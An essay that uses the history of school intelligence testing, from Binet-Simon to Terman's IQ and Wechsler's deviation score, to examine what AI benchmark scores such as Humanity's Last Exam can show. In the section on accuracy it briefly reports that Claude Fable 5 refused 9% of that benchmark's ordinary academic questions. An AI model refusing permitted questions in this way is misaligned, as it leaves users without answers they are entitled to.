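# Intelligence testing in schools as a precedent for judging AI systems by benchmark scores

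## The question and the terms needed to follow it

An intelligence test is a set of short tasks that an examiner gives under fixed conditions and scores against other people's results. The French psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon published one of the first in 1905, to identify pupils who needed special classes. Within twenty years psychologists had turned such results into a single number, the intelligence quotient or IQ, which schools used to stream children and politicians used in arguments about immigration. Companies that build AI systems now publish somewhat similar numbers. They test a system on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and report one figure. Customers and governments read that figure as a measure of how capable the system is. Does the history of intelligence tests in schools show that one such number can mislead people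 about what an AI system can do?

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) already compares IQ tests with benchmarks. The comparison may be too simple, because a school placing a child uses scores differently from a company choosing a model. Understanding where that difference matters requires some history and a few terms from testing.

### Why schools wanted a test

Before school attendance was compulsory, a child who could not keep up in class often just stopped coming, and the authorities did not notice. Van Sickle, superintendent of the Baltimore schools, described how this changed in *Provision for Exceptional Children in the Public Schools*. Philadelphia's superintendent had once reported that no neighbourhood had enough "backward" children to fill a special class. By 1900, with the attendance law in force, the city's schools reported 1,122 of them. Van Sickle did not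 believe that the number of such children had grown, only that the law now kept them in school.

Classrooms were already crowded. In England, according to The Independent's *Educational notes*, the number of pupils in elementary schools nearly tripled between 1870 and 1890, to almost five million, and until 1909 no rule limited classes even to sixty pupils. Van Sickle argued for separate classes largely for the sake of the other pupils, complaining that teachers were spending half their energy on a twentieth of the class. He gave no measurements to support that figure, but it shows how the problem looked to an administrator.

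Some children were easy to identify as unable to do regular school work. In November 1907 the St. Louis superintendent listed 181 such pupils and described nine of them as typical. The nine were between nine and fourteen and a half years old and had spent three to six years at school, and four had never got past the first grade. Children closer to the borderline were harder to classify. Baltimore had authorised "ungraded" classes in 1902, and teachers at first valued them mainly as a place to send unruly boys. When the city later tried to separate the unruly pupils from the slow learners, Van Sickle found no clear boundary between the two types and asked the health commissioner's medical examiners for help.

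Doctors had no clearer basis for their judgments. English law required every local authority to find the children who could not benefit from an ordinary school but could benefit from a special one. *The School Doctor and the Mentally Defective Child* (1916) complained that this work depended on overlapping legal definitions "on whose meaning no two experts agree". Administrators had to justify each placement to parents who might object and to a board that paid for the class. Unsurprisingly, they turned to social scientists for expertise (Minton, 1998, *Introduction to "New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level"*).

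### The early school psychologist

They got a new kind of specialist, who examined a child and recommended where and how the school should teach him. The American psychologist Lightner Witmer had begun such work in March 1896 at the University of Pennsylvania, when a teacher brought him a fourteen-year-old who could not learn to spell. *Clinical Psychology* (Witmer, 1907) describes the routine that grew out of that case. Parents or teachers brought in a child who was falling behind or was hard to manage. The clinic examined the child physically and mentally, referred him to an eye, ear, throat or nerve specialist if needed, and finished with a diagnosis and recommendations for medical treatment and teaching. Witmer's account contains no overall score. He saw few children each week and followed some of them for years.

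Arnold Gesell, a psychologist who had also trained as a doctor, took this role into government in 1915, when the Connecticut State Board of Education appointed him to a new post. According to NAEYC's *Our Proud Heritage. True Then, Truer Now*, he was the first person in the United States to hold the official title of school psychologist. (Fagan traces the phrase itself to an 1898 article by Hugo Münsterberg.) Miles (1964) writes in *Arnold Lucius Gesell* that Gesell spent much of his time visiting rural schools, where he identified "handicapped" pupils and worked out individual programmes with their teachers. Special classes followed in city schools and in county homes for dependent children.

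The early school psychologist was partly a clinician and partly a gatekeeper, and the balance varied. University at Buffalo's *The Emergence of Psycho-Educational Clinics in the US in the 1920s* describes a clinic for the New York City schools where the psychologist gave the Binet test while a medical inspector examined every child proposed for an ungraded class. *Situating Educational Psychology Practice* recounts that Denmark went further, making the psychologist's examination a compulsory step towards special education in 1949. By 1955, the Danish education ministry was stressing that the examination should include a measurement of intelligence.

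### From one question to a place on a leaderboard

A benchmark has no examiner in Witmer's sense. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions for large language models, the programs that produce text in reply to text. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) give several sample questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. In one, the model must give the number of paired tendons supported by a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail.

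A question was considered for the set only if the AI models of the day got it wrong. Contributors logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screening. Reviewers with graduate degrees then improved these questions and narrowed them down to a public set of 2,500, with a further private set held back.

To test a new model, the tester gives it the hummingbird question with a standard instruction to set out its reasoning and then give a final answer. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini in the original study, compares that answer with the contributor's and marks it right or wrong, allowing for harmless differences such as a fraction in place of a decimal. The tester repeats this for all 2,500 questions, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. Each question therefore counts for 0.04 of a percentage point, so the hummingbird question counts as much as the one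 that asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

In the published results, GPT-4o scored 2.7% (±0.6 points) and the later GPT-5 scored 25.3% (±1.7 points). These margins match the usual 95% interval for a percentage based on 2,500 questions, so they account for chance in which questions were included, but not for errors in the answer key or the judge's marking. The early scores were very low partly because the organisers had removed questions that models of the time could answer.

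A leaderboard is a public ranking by score. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* excludes questions with images, which leaves 2,158. In August 2026 the top three entries scored 55.5%, 54.9% and 54.4%. The gap between first and second is about thirteen questions, while the same 95% calculation gives a margin of roughly two points on each score. All the systems answer the same questions, so a direct comparison could be more precise, but the lead is still small. Each entry describes a particular set-up rather than a model alone. First place went to Claude Fable 5 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, standing in on some questions. Second and third place went to Claude Opus 5 at two different effort settings.

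### The vocabulary of testing

The hummingbird question is an *item*, meaning one question or task in a test or benchmark. For one item on the Binet-Simon scale, a child had to explain the difference between paper and cardboard. An *aggregate score* combines the results on many items or tests into one number. The 55.5% above is an aggregate over 2,158 items. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations. The school counterpart was the child's "mental level", which Binet and Simon worked out from passes and failures across the whole scale.

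A count of right answers means little without a *norm*, the performance of a reference group with which testers compare a score. In their 1908 revision, Binet and Simon placed a task at the six-year level if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it. A six-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a mental level of eight. For GPQA Diamond, an AI benchmark of 198 hard science questions, Artificial Analysis reports that experts with doctorates get 65% right, while skilled non-experts get 34% right even with access to the web. Binet compared children with other children, but the GPQA figures are used to compare a machine with people, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) warns that test scores can give an especially skewed picture of how machines compare with people.

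*Reliability* is how far a score would stay the same if someone repeated the measurement. One Binet-Simon task asked children to repeat three digits, and Minton notes that a slight error might mean only that the child was distracted. The same child might pass on another day. AI models' scores can also vary between runs. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that several leading models had failed to answer, yet models still scored above zero on the finished set. The organisers attribute this to noise, because a model can guess right on one run and wrong on the next, and they warn against reading small movements near zero as progress. Truong and Koyejo's 2026 textbook, *AI Measurement Science*, defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the test-takers. If a class's scores have a variance of 100 and chance accounts for 20 of it,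 the reliability is 0.8.

A *construct* is the underlying capacity a test is meant to measure, such as "intelligence" in schools or "reasoning" or "expert knowledge" in AI. It usually can't be observed directly, and people can disagree about what it is. The English scientist Francis Galton thought intelligence depended on keen senses, while Binet thought it lay in complex processes such as memory and comprehension, so they built quite different tests. Benchmark designers often leave the construct vague. *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, describes their review of more than 400 benchmarks, in which about half of the papers gave no clear definition of what they set out to measure.

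Two sets of scores correlate positively when test-takers who do well on one tend to do well on the other. The correlation coefficient measures the strength of that tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. It does not show what causes the relation.

*Validity* is how far the evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. The psychologist James McKeen Cattell brought Galton's approach to the United States, and by 1901 he and his students had found that sensory tests bore no relation to students' grades. Even if those tests had been perfectly repeatable, they would have been useless for predicting who would struggle in class. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the general rule that high validity requires high reliability but does not follow from it. Because validity applies to an interpretation of a score, the same score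 can support one conclusion but not another. The Center for AI Safety and its co-authors write that a high mark on Humanity's Last Exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could carry out research independently.

### Accuracy, meaning and use

People who argue about a test score are often arguing about different things. It helps to ask separately whether the score is accurate, what it measures, and what decisions people may base on it.

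Accuracy depends partly on chance error and partly on scoring rules. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Opus 4.8 answered those questions in its place, and the pair scored 53%, a record at the time. Counting the refusals as failures would have removed the points Opus 4.8 earned on them, which could be up to nine percentage points. Including Opus 4.8's answers suits a customer who will use the two models together, while counting refusals as failures suits someone who wants to know about Fable 5 alone. Some errors are also consistent. Truong and Koyejo point out that if a judge model favours answers because of where they appear, it will do so every time, and a reliability check can miss it.

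Even a perfectly accurate score does not show what caused it. Witmer describes a ten-year-old who did not know the letters of the alphabet after four years at school. Nobody doubted the result, but Witmer could not say whether the boy's brain had stopped developing or his schools had taught him badly. Retesting the boy would not have answered that question, and Witmer thought it would take at least three months of teaching and observation to find out. The same problem exists for AI systems. In Truong and Koyejo's view, average accuracy reveals very little about why these systems succeed or where they fail.

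Decisions depend on things that tests don't measure. Even if a test had identified the slow learners in Baltimore without error, whether to move them would still have depended on how good the special class was and how much weight the school board gave to their interests against those of the other pupils. With AI, the decisions include whether to release a system, how to regulate it, and where to direct research money. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) identifies directing research money as the original purpose of benchmarks for predictive models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 benchmark from the American defence research agency DARPA, on which the most advanced speech-recognition systems did no better than simple statistical methods. Although the benchmark covered only speech recognition, by Quanta's account the poor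 result contributed to a collapse of interest and funding across all of AI.

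## How Binet and Simon built a scale to choose pupils for special classes

In October 1904 the French Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission, which included Binet, to work out how "defective" children could benefit from schooling. The commission decided what kind of establishment to create, who would teach there and who could enter. A child could move from an ordinary school to a special class only after a medical and educational examination had certified that his intelligence kept him from benefiting from ordinary lessons as much as the average child. The commission did not say what the examiner should ask or how he should compare the child with normal children.

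In *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (1916), a translation of their papers from 1905 to 1911, Binet and Simon explain why this gap worried them. They argued that nobody would ever see a place in a special class as a distinction, so children who did not need one had to be spared it. Too many mistakes would also ruin the new classes' reputation.

### Doctors, teachers and the power to decide

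The commission's silence also allowed a dispute over who should choose the pupils. Désiré-Magloire Bourneville, who ran the children's section of the Bicêtre asylum near Paris, had argued for decades that doctors should decide which children were unfit for ordinary lessons, and that these children belonged in asylums that provided teaching. Binet wanted to keep them in the school system and thought that psychologists could identify them. He and Simon accepted that a child of normal intelligence might still need confinement because of epilepsy or dangerous impulses. But they cited another doctor, Sollier, who found the teaching at Bicêtre "very little different from the education of normal children". If Sollier was right, a child who was merely slow had little to gain from an asylum.

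Binet and Simon drew much of their case against the doctors from the doctors' own certificates. French doctors used "idiot" for the lowest level of intelligence, "imbecile" for the middle and "débile" ("moron" in the American translation) for the level nearest normal, but they did not agree on the boundaries between these labels. Dr Blin, a physician at the Vaucluse asylum, described a child who had arrived with four certificates, each with a different label: imbecile, idiot, débile and degenerate. At Bicêtre, the admissions office had sent Bourneville more than thirty débiles in four years, but only two patients had left with that label. Binet and Simon concluded that the labels had changed between admission and discharge. The figures alone don't prove this, since some of the thirty may still have been there.

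Binet and Simon also saw a conflict of interest. The only way to tell whether six years in an institution had helped a child was to compare his certificate on entry with his certificate on discharge. A doctor who ran the institution might, without realising it, rate children too low when they came in and too high when they left, which would make his methods look better than they were. Binet and Simon said they were accusing nobody, though they had given the Bicêtre figures one page earlier.

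In 1908 Binet and Simon added test results for 25 children from the Sainte-Anne asylum in Paris, whom one of them had examined. Three were at the normal level for their age and two were a year ahead. A doctor had certified one of the three, a seven-year-old, as an "idiot", noting that he could not read or write. Binet and Simon replied that one might as well reproach a three-year-old for not playing the piano. Using the new scale to show that doctors were wrong assumes that the scale was right, but the objection about reading does not depend on the scale.

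Teachers had no common method either. For the 1911 paper, Binet collected about forty written answers from teachers on how often they misjudged a pupil's intelligence. Some admitted to one or two mistakes in a whole career, others to misjudging one pupil in three. He then asked three teachers to examine five children they did not know. Two of the children gave identical replies to one question, and one teacher admitted he had marked one of them higher because he thought that child was brighter. This is probably the best argument for a standard test in Binet's papers, because a fixed question with a fixed marking rule would have prevented the unequal marks.

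### The thirty tests of 1905

Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, set out the first version of the scale, thirty short tests in rising order of difficulty. He and Simon had worked on it at the Salpêtrière hospital and then in Paris primary schools, and they tried it on about fifty normal children as well as on backward ones. The examiner was to give at least ten tests, each lasting no more than about two minutes, in the roughly twenty minutes before the child tired.

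In the easiest test, the examiner moved a lighted match in front of the child and watched whether his eyes or head followed it. Further up the scale, the child had to arrange five identical-looking boxes, weighing 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 grams, in order of weight. Near the top, the child had to imagine a clock's hands at twenty past six, swap the long hand with the short one, and say what time it would be, without looking at a clock or drawing one. The answer is half past four. A child who got this right could then explain why the answer is not quite exact. At half past four the short hand should be halfway between the four and the five, but after the swap it points straight at the four. In the last test, the child had to explain the difference between esteem and affection.

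Binet thought the core of intelligence was judgment, which he also called good sense, and that a person could have an excellent memory without it. At the time, he was observing a girl whose memory was far better than his own but whom he classed as an imbecile. The examiner therefore paid more attention to absurd answers than to ordinary mistakes. A child who heard "3, 0, 8" and repeated "2, 3, 4, 5" had made a serious error, especially if he seemed pleased with it. In one trap, the examiner asked for objects on the table and then, in the same tone, for a button that was not there, to see whether the child would hand over something else. The examiner marked answers with a plus, a minus or a fraction, and absurd ones with an exclamation mark.

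These tests were one of three methods that Binet wanted examiners to combine. The other two were a medical examination for bodily signs of low intelligence and a pedagogical examination of how much the child had learned. Binet considered the psychological tests the most direct of the three but thought the diagnosis too difficult to make with any one method.

### Adding ages in 1908

The 1905 tests were arranged in order but not by age. An examiner could see that one child had got further than another, but could not easily say whether a particular eight-year-old was behind. In 1908 Binet and Simon extended the tests and grouped them by age, from three to thirteen, with three to eight tests for each year.

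Binet and Simon found the right age for a test by trying it on children of different ages. In one test, the child had to put two card triangles together to make a rectangle. Only a third of four-year-olds could do it, but hardly one in twelve five-year-olds failed, so they made it a test for age five. Some results surprised them, such as the finding that children who can repeat three digits at age four cannot repeat five until age seven.

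If Binet and Simon had been allowed only one test, they would have kept the one that used the same pictures at three different ages. One picture shows a man and a woman on a bench. Three-year-olds name the man, the woman and the bench. Seven-year-olds say that the couple are sleeping. Twelve-year-olds try to explain the scene, for example by saying that these are unfortunate people with no home to go to.

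To check the whole scale, Binet and Simon examined 203 Paris schoolchildren one at a time, for at least half an hour each. Of these, 103 scored exactly at the level for their age, 44 scored above it and 56 below. Only 14 were at least two years ahead or behind. Binet and Simon took this as strong confirmation of the scale, and remarked that intelligence seemed to vary less between children than height did.

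That conclusion was unsafe, for a reason Binet explained only in 1911. He and Simon had asked the head teachers for pupils who were making normal progress at school, so their sample can have included few very slow or very quick children. When two head teachers, Levistre and Morlé, later tested about a hundred pupils without this filter, some scored three years or more away from the level for their age. The selection mattered because Binet and Simon had already used the 1908 figures to decide when a delay should cause concern. They treated a one-year delay as insignificant because it was common, but a two-year delay as a reason to ask whether the child was "subnormal", because it occurred in only about seven children in a hundred. Leaving out the slower pupils would have made a two-year delay look rarer than it was.

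### How one child got a score

Under the 1908 rule, a child's level started at the highest age at which he passed all the tests but one. He gained one year for passing at least five harder tests, or two years for at least ten. One of the published examples is a seven-year-old, René T., who failed only one of the eight tests for his age, because he did not recognise a five-franc coin. He also passed three tests for age eight, four for age nine and one for age ten. These eight passes earned him one year, so his level was eight. One of them was for definitions. Asked what a horse was, he said that it was made of meat, which counted as a pass because younger children say only what a thing is for.

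The 1911 revision made the arithmetic more regular. Binet dropped tests that he now thought depended too much on school, such as reading and writing from dictation, and others that parents might simply have taught, such as the days of the week. He moved the hardest tests to higher ages, because too many children were failing them, and added new ones, including a group for adults. From age six upwards each level now had five tests, each worth a fifth of a year. The starting point was the age at which the child passed everything. Binet's example is an eight-year-old with these results:

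| Tests for age | Passed out of five | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | starting level of 6 years |
| 7 | 2 | 2/5 of a year |
| 8 | 3 | 3/5 of a year |
| 9 | 2 | 2/5 of a year |
| 10 | 1 | 1/5 of a year |

The child's level is 6 + 8/5 = 7.6 years, which is just under five months behind his age. The 1908 rule, applied to the same passes and failures, would have put him at seven, a full year behind. Binet and Simon had warned in 1908 that any scoring rule was partly arbitrary and that another rule might give quite different results.

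Binet did not trust the decimal, which he said varied noticeably from one examination to the next. He published a trial in which one of his students tested five children, all about nine years old, twice in two weeks. In the second session, the children passed fourteen tests they had failed in the first and failed two they had passed. The average net gain was 2.4 tests per child, or nearly half a year, which Binet attributed to their getting used to the situation. Five children are far too few to estimate reliability. Still, a shift of half a year could change the decision for a child close to the two-year line, though it would rarely matter for one who was three years behind.

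### The limits they stated

Binet wrote in 1905 that the scale did not, properly speaking, measure intelligence, because two minds cannot be laid side by side as two lengths can. The scale ranked children, and he thought a ranking was as good as a measure for practical purposes. Counting each test as a fifth of a year goes further than ranking, because it gives every test the same value. The method does not show that the step from six to seven years is as large as the step from eleven to twelve.

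The scale also described only the child's present state, not the cause of a delay or whether the child would catch up. In 1908 Binet and Simon repeated that they did not know whether a child who tested as an imbecile would stay at that level or later become a "moron". In his book *Les idées modernes sur les enfants* (1909), Binet protested against the view that intelligence was a fixed quantity that nobody could increase, which he called a "brutal pessimism". He and a school inspector named Belot had already introduced exercises in attention and self-control, which Binet called mental orthopedics, into the special classes in Paris. He thought that these pupils had to learn how to learn before they could benefit from grammar.

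Parents were another source of error. Those who wanted a child to stay in the ordinary school would say that he understood everything, while others might even teach him to feign weakness to get him a place in an institution with free board and lodging. Binet therefore wanted examiners to be able to check what parents told them, or to do without it.

The examiner was a source of error too. Binet and Simon insisted that their method was not like the weighing machine at a railway station, which prints a ticket for anyone who steps on. A beginner needed five or six two-hour practice sessions, with about twenty children in all. By 1911, however, Binet thought the best method was the one that demanded the least skill and knowledge of the examiner. He never quite settled how far the result should depend on the examiner's judgment.

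Finally, the scale missed much of what a pupil needs in class. Binet had asked some special-class pupils to cross out certain letters on a printed page, expecting them to do badly because of poor attention. They did as well as normal children, and he suspected that having an adult beside them had kept them working. With a colleague, he then had 17 pupils do the task both under supervision and at a table with classmates. He classed a pupil as inattentive if he crossed out fewer letters when left with the others, and these classifications matched the teacher's opinion in 14 cases. An intelligence test could not reveal this difference because the examiner sat close by.

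For these reasons, Binet and Simon did not want the decision to depend on the test alone. Whatever a child scored, they did not consider him "subnormal" if he could keep up with the lessons for his age.

### Where they claimed more

Binet was less careful about schooling. In 1905 he claimed that he and Simon had succeeded in "completely disregarding the acquired information of the subject", because nothing in the tests required reading, writing or learning by rote. But in the same tests, children had to say how a poppy resembles blood, and he noted that some Parisian children had never seen a poppy.

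The 1908 version did include reading and dictation, and Binet and Simon acknowledged that a result depended on intelligence, what a child had picked up at home, what he had learned at school, and his command of language. But they were confident that an examiner could still recognise a gifted child with little schooling, because he would do well on tests such as arranging weights or interpreting pictures. René, for example, failed on reading, writing and the months of the year, and they excused most of his failures as lack of instruction. That was probably fair to René, but it relied on the examiner's opinion about which failures to excuse.

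The best evidence against a clean separation came from Brussels, where Ovide Decroly and Julia Degand tried the tests on 43 pupils at their private school, whose parents included doctors, professors and lawyers. On average these children were a year and a half ahead of the Paris norm, and Binet thought their lead was clearest in tests involving language. He considered heredity, education and the small classes of eight to ten pupils as explanations, and said it would be difficult to separate them. Morlé compared pupils within his own school, in a poor part of Paris, and found no link between test level and family circumstances, though Binet suspected the families there differed too little for one to show.

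Binet's norm came from schools in the poor and middling districts of Paris, so he sensibly concluded that anyone who got different results elsewhere should consider social conditions before blaming the tests. A child described as "a year behind" was therefore a year behind the pupils of a few Paris schools.

Binet and Simon made a bolder proposal about adults. After studying twenty hospital patients from the Paris working class, none of whom passed more than two of six chosen tests, they proposed that anyone from that class who passed four of the six was normal. They hoped this was not "dangerously precise", but they also recommended the six tests to experts advising the criminal courts and suggested testing army recruits.

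### The law of 1909 and the use of the scale in France

On 15 April 1909 France passed a law on the schooling of backward children. It allowed local authorities to open "improvement classes" (*classes de perfectionnement*) attached to ordinary primary schools, as well as separate special schools, but did not require them to. A commission of the primary school inspector, a head or teacher from a special school, and a doctor would decide which children to admit. Binet got the classes he wanted within the school system, and doctors kept a role in admissions. The law did not prescribe the Binet-Simon scale or any other test.

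Binet and Simon first checked the school record for pupils who were three years behind in their studies without having missed much school. They turned to the tests when the record was missing or unclear. In one group of about twenty children whom teachers had proposed for a special class, three were only a year behind on the tests, and these three went to an ordinary school. Another child, eleven-year-old Germaine, had moved to a new district, where a headmistress turned her away, officially because the school was full. Binet and Simon believed the real reason was her poor work. She was at least three years behind in reading and arithmetic, but barely a year behind in intelligence according to the tests.

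In these cases the score spared children a place in a special class that their schoolwork alone might have led to. It could also have kept out some pupils who needed a place. Of 14 pupils who were three years behind at school, four were only one year behind on the tests, so the two-year rule would have kept them in ordinary classes. Binet and Simon did not report how the children they sent back got on afterwards, so we cannot tell how often the score was right.

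Few local authorities in France opened improvement classes before the First World War, and Binet died in 1911. The scale seems to have played little part in routine admissions there during those years. It spread much faster in the United States, where the psychologist Henry Goddard's laboratory in Vineland, New Jersey, had distributed 88,000 record forms by 1916. Goddard had first published the 1908 scale as a summary that cut ninety pages to sixteen. He later blamed that summary for critics' misunderstandings of Binet and Simon's purpose, and published the full translation to correct them.

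## How test results were reduced to a single quotient

Goddard did not like the 1908 scale when he first read about it, because grading intelligence by years seemed too easy, and he set the article aside for some weeks. He tried the scale on the children at Vineland only because the 1905 tests were working poorly for him, and found that its results agreed with the institution's experience of the children. He published a first summary in January 1910. By 1916 his laboratory had distributed 22,000 copies of a sixteen-page pamphlet of the scale, which included some changes for American children.

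The sixteen-page pamphlet had room for the tasks but for little of Binet and Simon's discussion, such as their warning that any scoring rule was partly arbitrary. In his introduction to their collected papers, Goddard called the pamphlet a "mutilated form" of their work and admitted an "injustice" to them. He was still delighted with how useful it had been, and he did not discuss whether examiners who had read only the pamphlet had misjudged any children.

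### Dividing by age

Goddard's examiners still reported a level in years. The German psychologist William Stern proposed the next reduction in *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence* (Stern, 1914), which he had finished in German in October 1912. He divided the child's mental age by the child's actual age, so that a child exactly at the normal level got 1. American psychologists multiplied the result by 100:

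IQ = (mental age ÷ actual age) × 100

Dividing mental age by actual age took account of the fact that a one-year lag is serious at three and minor at ten. In *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1916), the American psychologist Lewis Terman explained that he expected a child who was one year behind at three to be two years behind at six, three at nine and four at twelve. That child's IQ is 67 at all four ages. Binet and Simon's two-year rule would have missed the child at three. It would also have treated a six-year-old with a mental age of four (IQ 67) like a twelve-year-old with a mental age of ten (IQ 83).

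But the quotient alone does not show a child's mental age. A child of five with a mental age of four gets 80, and so does a child of ten with a mental age of eight, although the first is one year behind and the second is two. They need different lessons. In Terman's version of the scale, counting four pennies is a task for age four and counting backwards from twenty is a task for age eight. Anyone who knows the child's age can work out the mental age from the quotient, but a score of 80 alone does not help in choosing a lesson.

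### Terman's revision and its classes

Terman, who taught at Stanford University, published his revision of the scale, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916. He had found the original too easy for young children and too hard for older ones. This mattered more once psychologists divided a child's mental age by their actual age. Terman estimated that on earlier versions an average child would score 110 or 115 at five, about 100 at nine and only 85 or 90 at fourteen, and so would seem to become less intelligent.

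To correct this, Terman and his colleagues tested about 1,000 children in schools of average social status. They took every child within two months of a birthday, but excluded the foreign-born from the results. Terman then moved items (he called them tests, as Binet had) up or down the scale and changed the pass marks until the median mental age in each age group matched the actual age. This took three rounds of rescoring. The finished scale had 90 items, 36 more than Binet's last version, and a median IQ close to 100 at every age from four to fourteen.

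A German critic, W. Peters, pointed out that this steadiness came from the construction of the scale. In 1925 Stern, in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, agreed. An average of 100 at every age showed that the designer had put the items in the right places, and nothing about how children develop. To find out whether a particular child's IQ stayed the same, someone had to test that child again years later. American psychologists had done so, and Stern reported that about half of the second scores fell within five points of the first, while a change of fifteen points had a chance of about one in twenty. He considered this steady enough to speak of constancy in practice. For a child who scored 72, though, five points was enough to change the label Terman would have given:

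| IQ | Terman's label in 1916 |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Definitely feeble-minded |
| 70–80 | Border-line deficient |
| 80–90 | Dull |
| 90–110 | Normal or average |
| 110–120 | Superior |
| 120–140 | Very superior |
| Above 140 | Genius or "near" genius |

Terman called the boundaries between classes "absolutely arbitrary". His data had no gaps between them, because scores became rarer with distance from the middle. About 60% of the children scored between 90 and 110, and about 1% scored 70 or below.

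Terman wanted everyone with a quotient below 70 to be considered feeble-minded. The usual definition at the time, which came from England, depended on whether a person could compete on equal terms with others or manage his own affairs with ordinary prudence, and Terman thought this too vague. He described two boys with low scores who could pass as normal in simple surroundings, and insisted that as far as intelligence was concerned "the tests have told the truth". Binet and Simon had refused to call a child subnormal if he could keep up with the lessons for his age, but Terman's cutoff had no such exception.

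But he did not want examiners to rely on the IQ alone. He asked them to record the child's health, home, school history and behaviour during the test, and wrote that people who thought the scale was sufficient by itself were mistaken. A school that received only the IQ had none of this information.

### The same total from different items

Up to age ten, Terman's scale has six items for each year, and each item passed adds two months to the mental age. The first child in this table comes from Terman's worked example. The second is invented to show another way to reach the same total.

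| Items for age | Passed by the first child | Passed by the second child |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 17 |

Both children start with credit for the first five years. Seventeen items add 34 months, which gives each a mental age of seven years and ten months, or 94 months. If both are nine years and nine months old (117 months), both have an IQ of 94 ÷ 117 × 100, which is 80.

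The first child failed an item for seven-year-olds, perhaps tying a bow-knot or repeating five digits, but passed one for ten-year-olds, perhaps spotting what is absurd in a statement. The second child did almost everything expected at eight and nothing beyond it. A teacher would want to know which child was joining the class. Terman expected this scatter, partly because abilities are uneven and partly because of accidents of experience, and he described the total as "a kind of average". He told examiners to write down answers almost word for word, so the record booklet preserved differences that the IQ left out. Two AI systems can likewise reach the same index score by doing well on different benchmarks.

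### Why the quotient broke down

Dividing by age makes sense only while performance keeps rising with age, and Terman thought it rose very little after fifteen or sixteen. An average forty-year-old with a mental age of sixteen would have an IQ of 40, which is absurd, so he counted everyone over sixteen as sixteen. An eighteen-year-old and a sixty-year-old who each have a mental age of twelve then both get 75.

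This left a problem with above-average adults. If typical performance stops improving at sixteen, a mental age of nineteen doesn't correspond to typical performance at any age. Terman added two groups of harder items and made each item worth five or six months, values that he admitted were "in a sense arbitrary". He chose them because they made ordinary adults score at the level he called average. An adult who passed every item would have a mental age of nineteen and a half, and so an IQ of 122. No adult could come close to the "genius" class, although Terman had tested a ten-year-old who scored 142.

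His evidence about ordinary adults was thin, too. To show the spread of their mental ages, he used 62 people, 30 of them businessmen and 32 high-school pupils over sixteen. His other older subjects were mainly unemployed men and young delinquents.

Children's quotients had a different fault. Terman had fixed the middle of the scores at each age but not how widely they spread. He believed the spread was constant anyway, with the middle half of children between about 93 and 108 at every age from five to fourteen. Figures from the American psychologist David Wechsler, which Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, reports, contradict this. They use the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two people in a hundred are more than two standard deviations below the average. A child exactly that far below would have these IQs:

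| Age | IQ two standard deviations below average | Size of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76 | 12 points |
| 10 | 81 | 9.5 points |
| 14 | 84 | 8 points |

So a child who kept the same rank among children of the same age would appear to gain eight points and would move out of Terman's "border-line" class. A child whose quotient stayed at 80 would fall in rank. On the normal curve, about five six-year-olds in a hundred would score 80 or less, but only about two ten-year-olds and fewer than one fourteen-year-old. A school that sent everyone below 80 to a special class would apply a much stricter standard at six than at fourteen.

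By 1937, when he and his colleague Maud Merrill revised the scale, Terman knew that a year of mental age did not stay the same size as children grew. According to Akbay, Terman kept the quotient because the people who gave the test knew little statistics. While the revision was at the printer's, Time magazine reported that examiners had used the 1916 version to score some 250,000 people in the previous year.

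### Wechsler's score by position

Wechsler, the chief psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, gave up mental age altogether. Most tests that psychologists then used on adults had no norms for anyone over eighteen, and he introduced a scale made for adults in *The Measurement of Adult Intelligence* (1939). He compared each person's total with the totals of people of about the same age, and measured the gap in standard deviations. The unit was not new. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had used the standard deviation of an age group to place test questions on a scale in *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* (1925). In its modern form, the calculation is:

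IQ = 100 + 15 × (person's total − average for the age group) ÷ standard deviation of the age group

The standard deviation of 15 points comes from a choice Wechsler made. He wanted the average to stay near the familiar 100, and he assigned a score of 90 to a person one "probable error" below it. On a normal curve, half of all people lie within one probable error of the average, a distance of about 0.67 standard deviations. Ten points therefore cover about 0.67 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 15 points.

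Suppose people in their twenties average 50 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A twenty-five-year-old who scores 40 is one standard deviation below the average and gets an IQ of 85, which is higher than about 16% of that age group. If people in their sixties average 44 points with the same standard deviation, a sixty-five-year-old who also scores 40 gets an IQ of 94.

Wechsler's score solved both problems with the quotient. Adults no longer needed an imaginary mental age, and a given IQ corresponded to the same rank at every age, provided the scores in each age group were distributed in roughly the same way. But the IQ now measured performance only relative to others of the same age, so a person whose performance declines with age keeps the same IQ as long as everyone else's declines equally. Multiplying Stern's quotient by a person's age gave their mental age, but recovering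 a level of performance from Wechsler's score requires the norm tables. Psychologists still called the score a quotient, although they no longer divided by age.

Real scores did not fit the normal curve perfectly. Akbay notes that Wechsler's 1958 results were skewed towards the low end, and that Wechsler thought the difference too small to matter in practice. He may have been right for most people, but a misfit at the low end would matter most for the children whom schools were considering for special classes.

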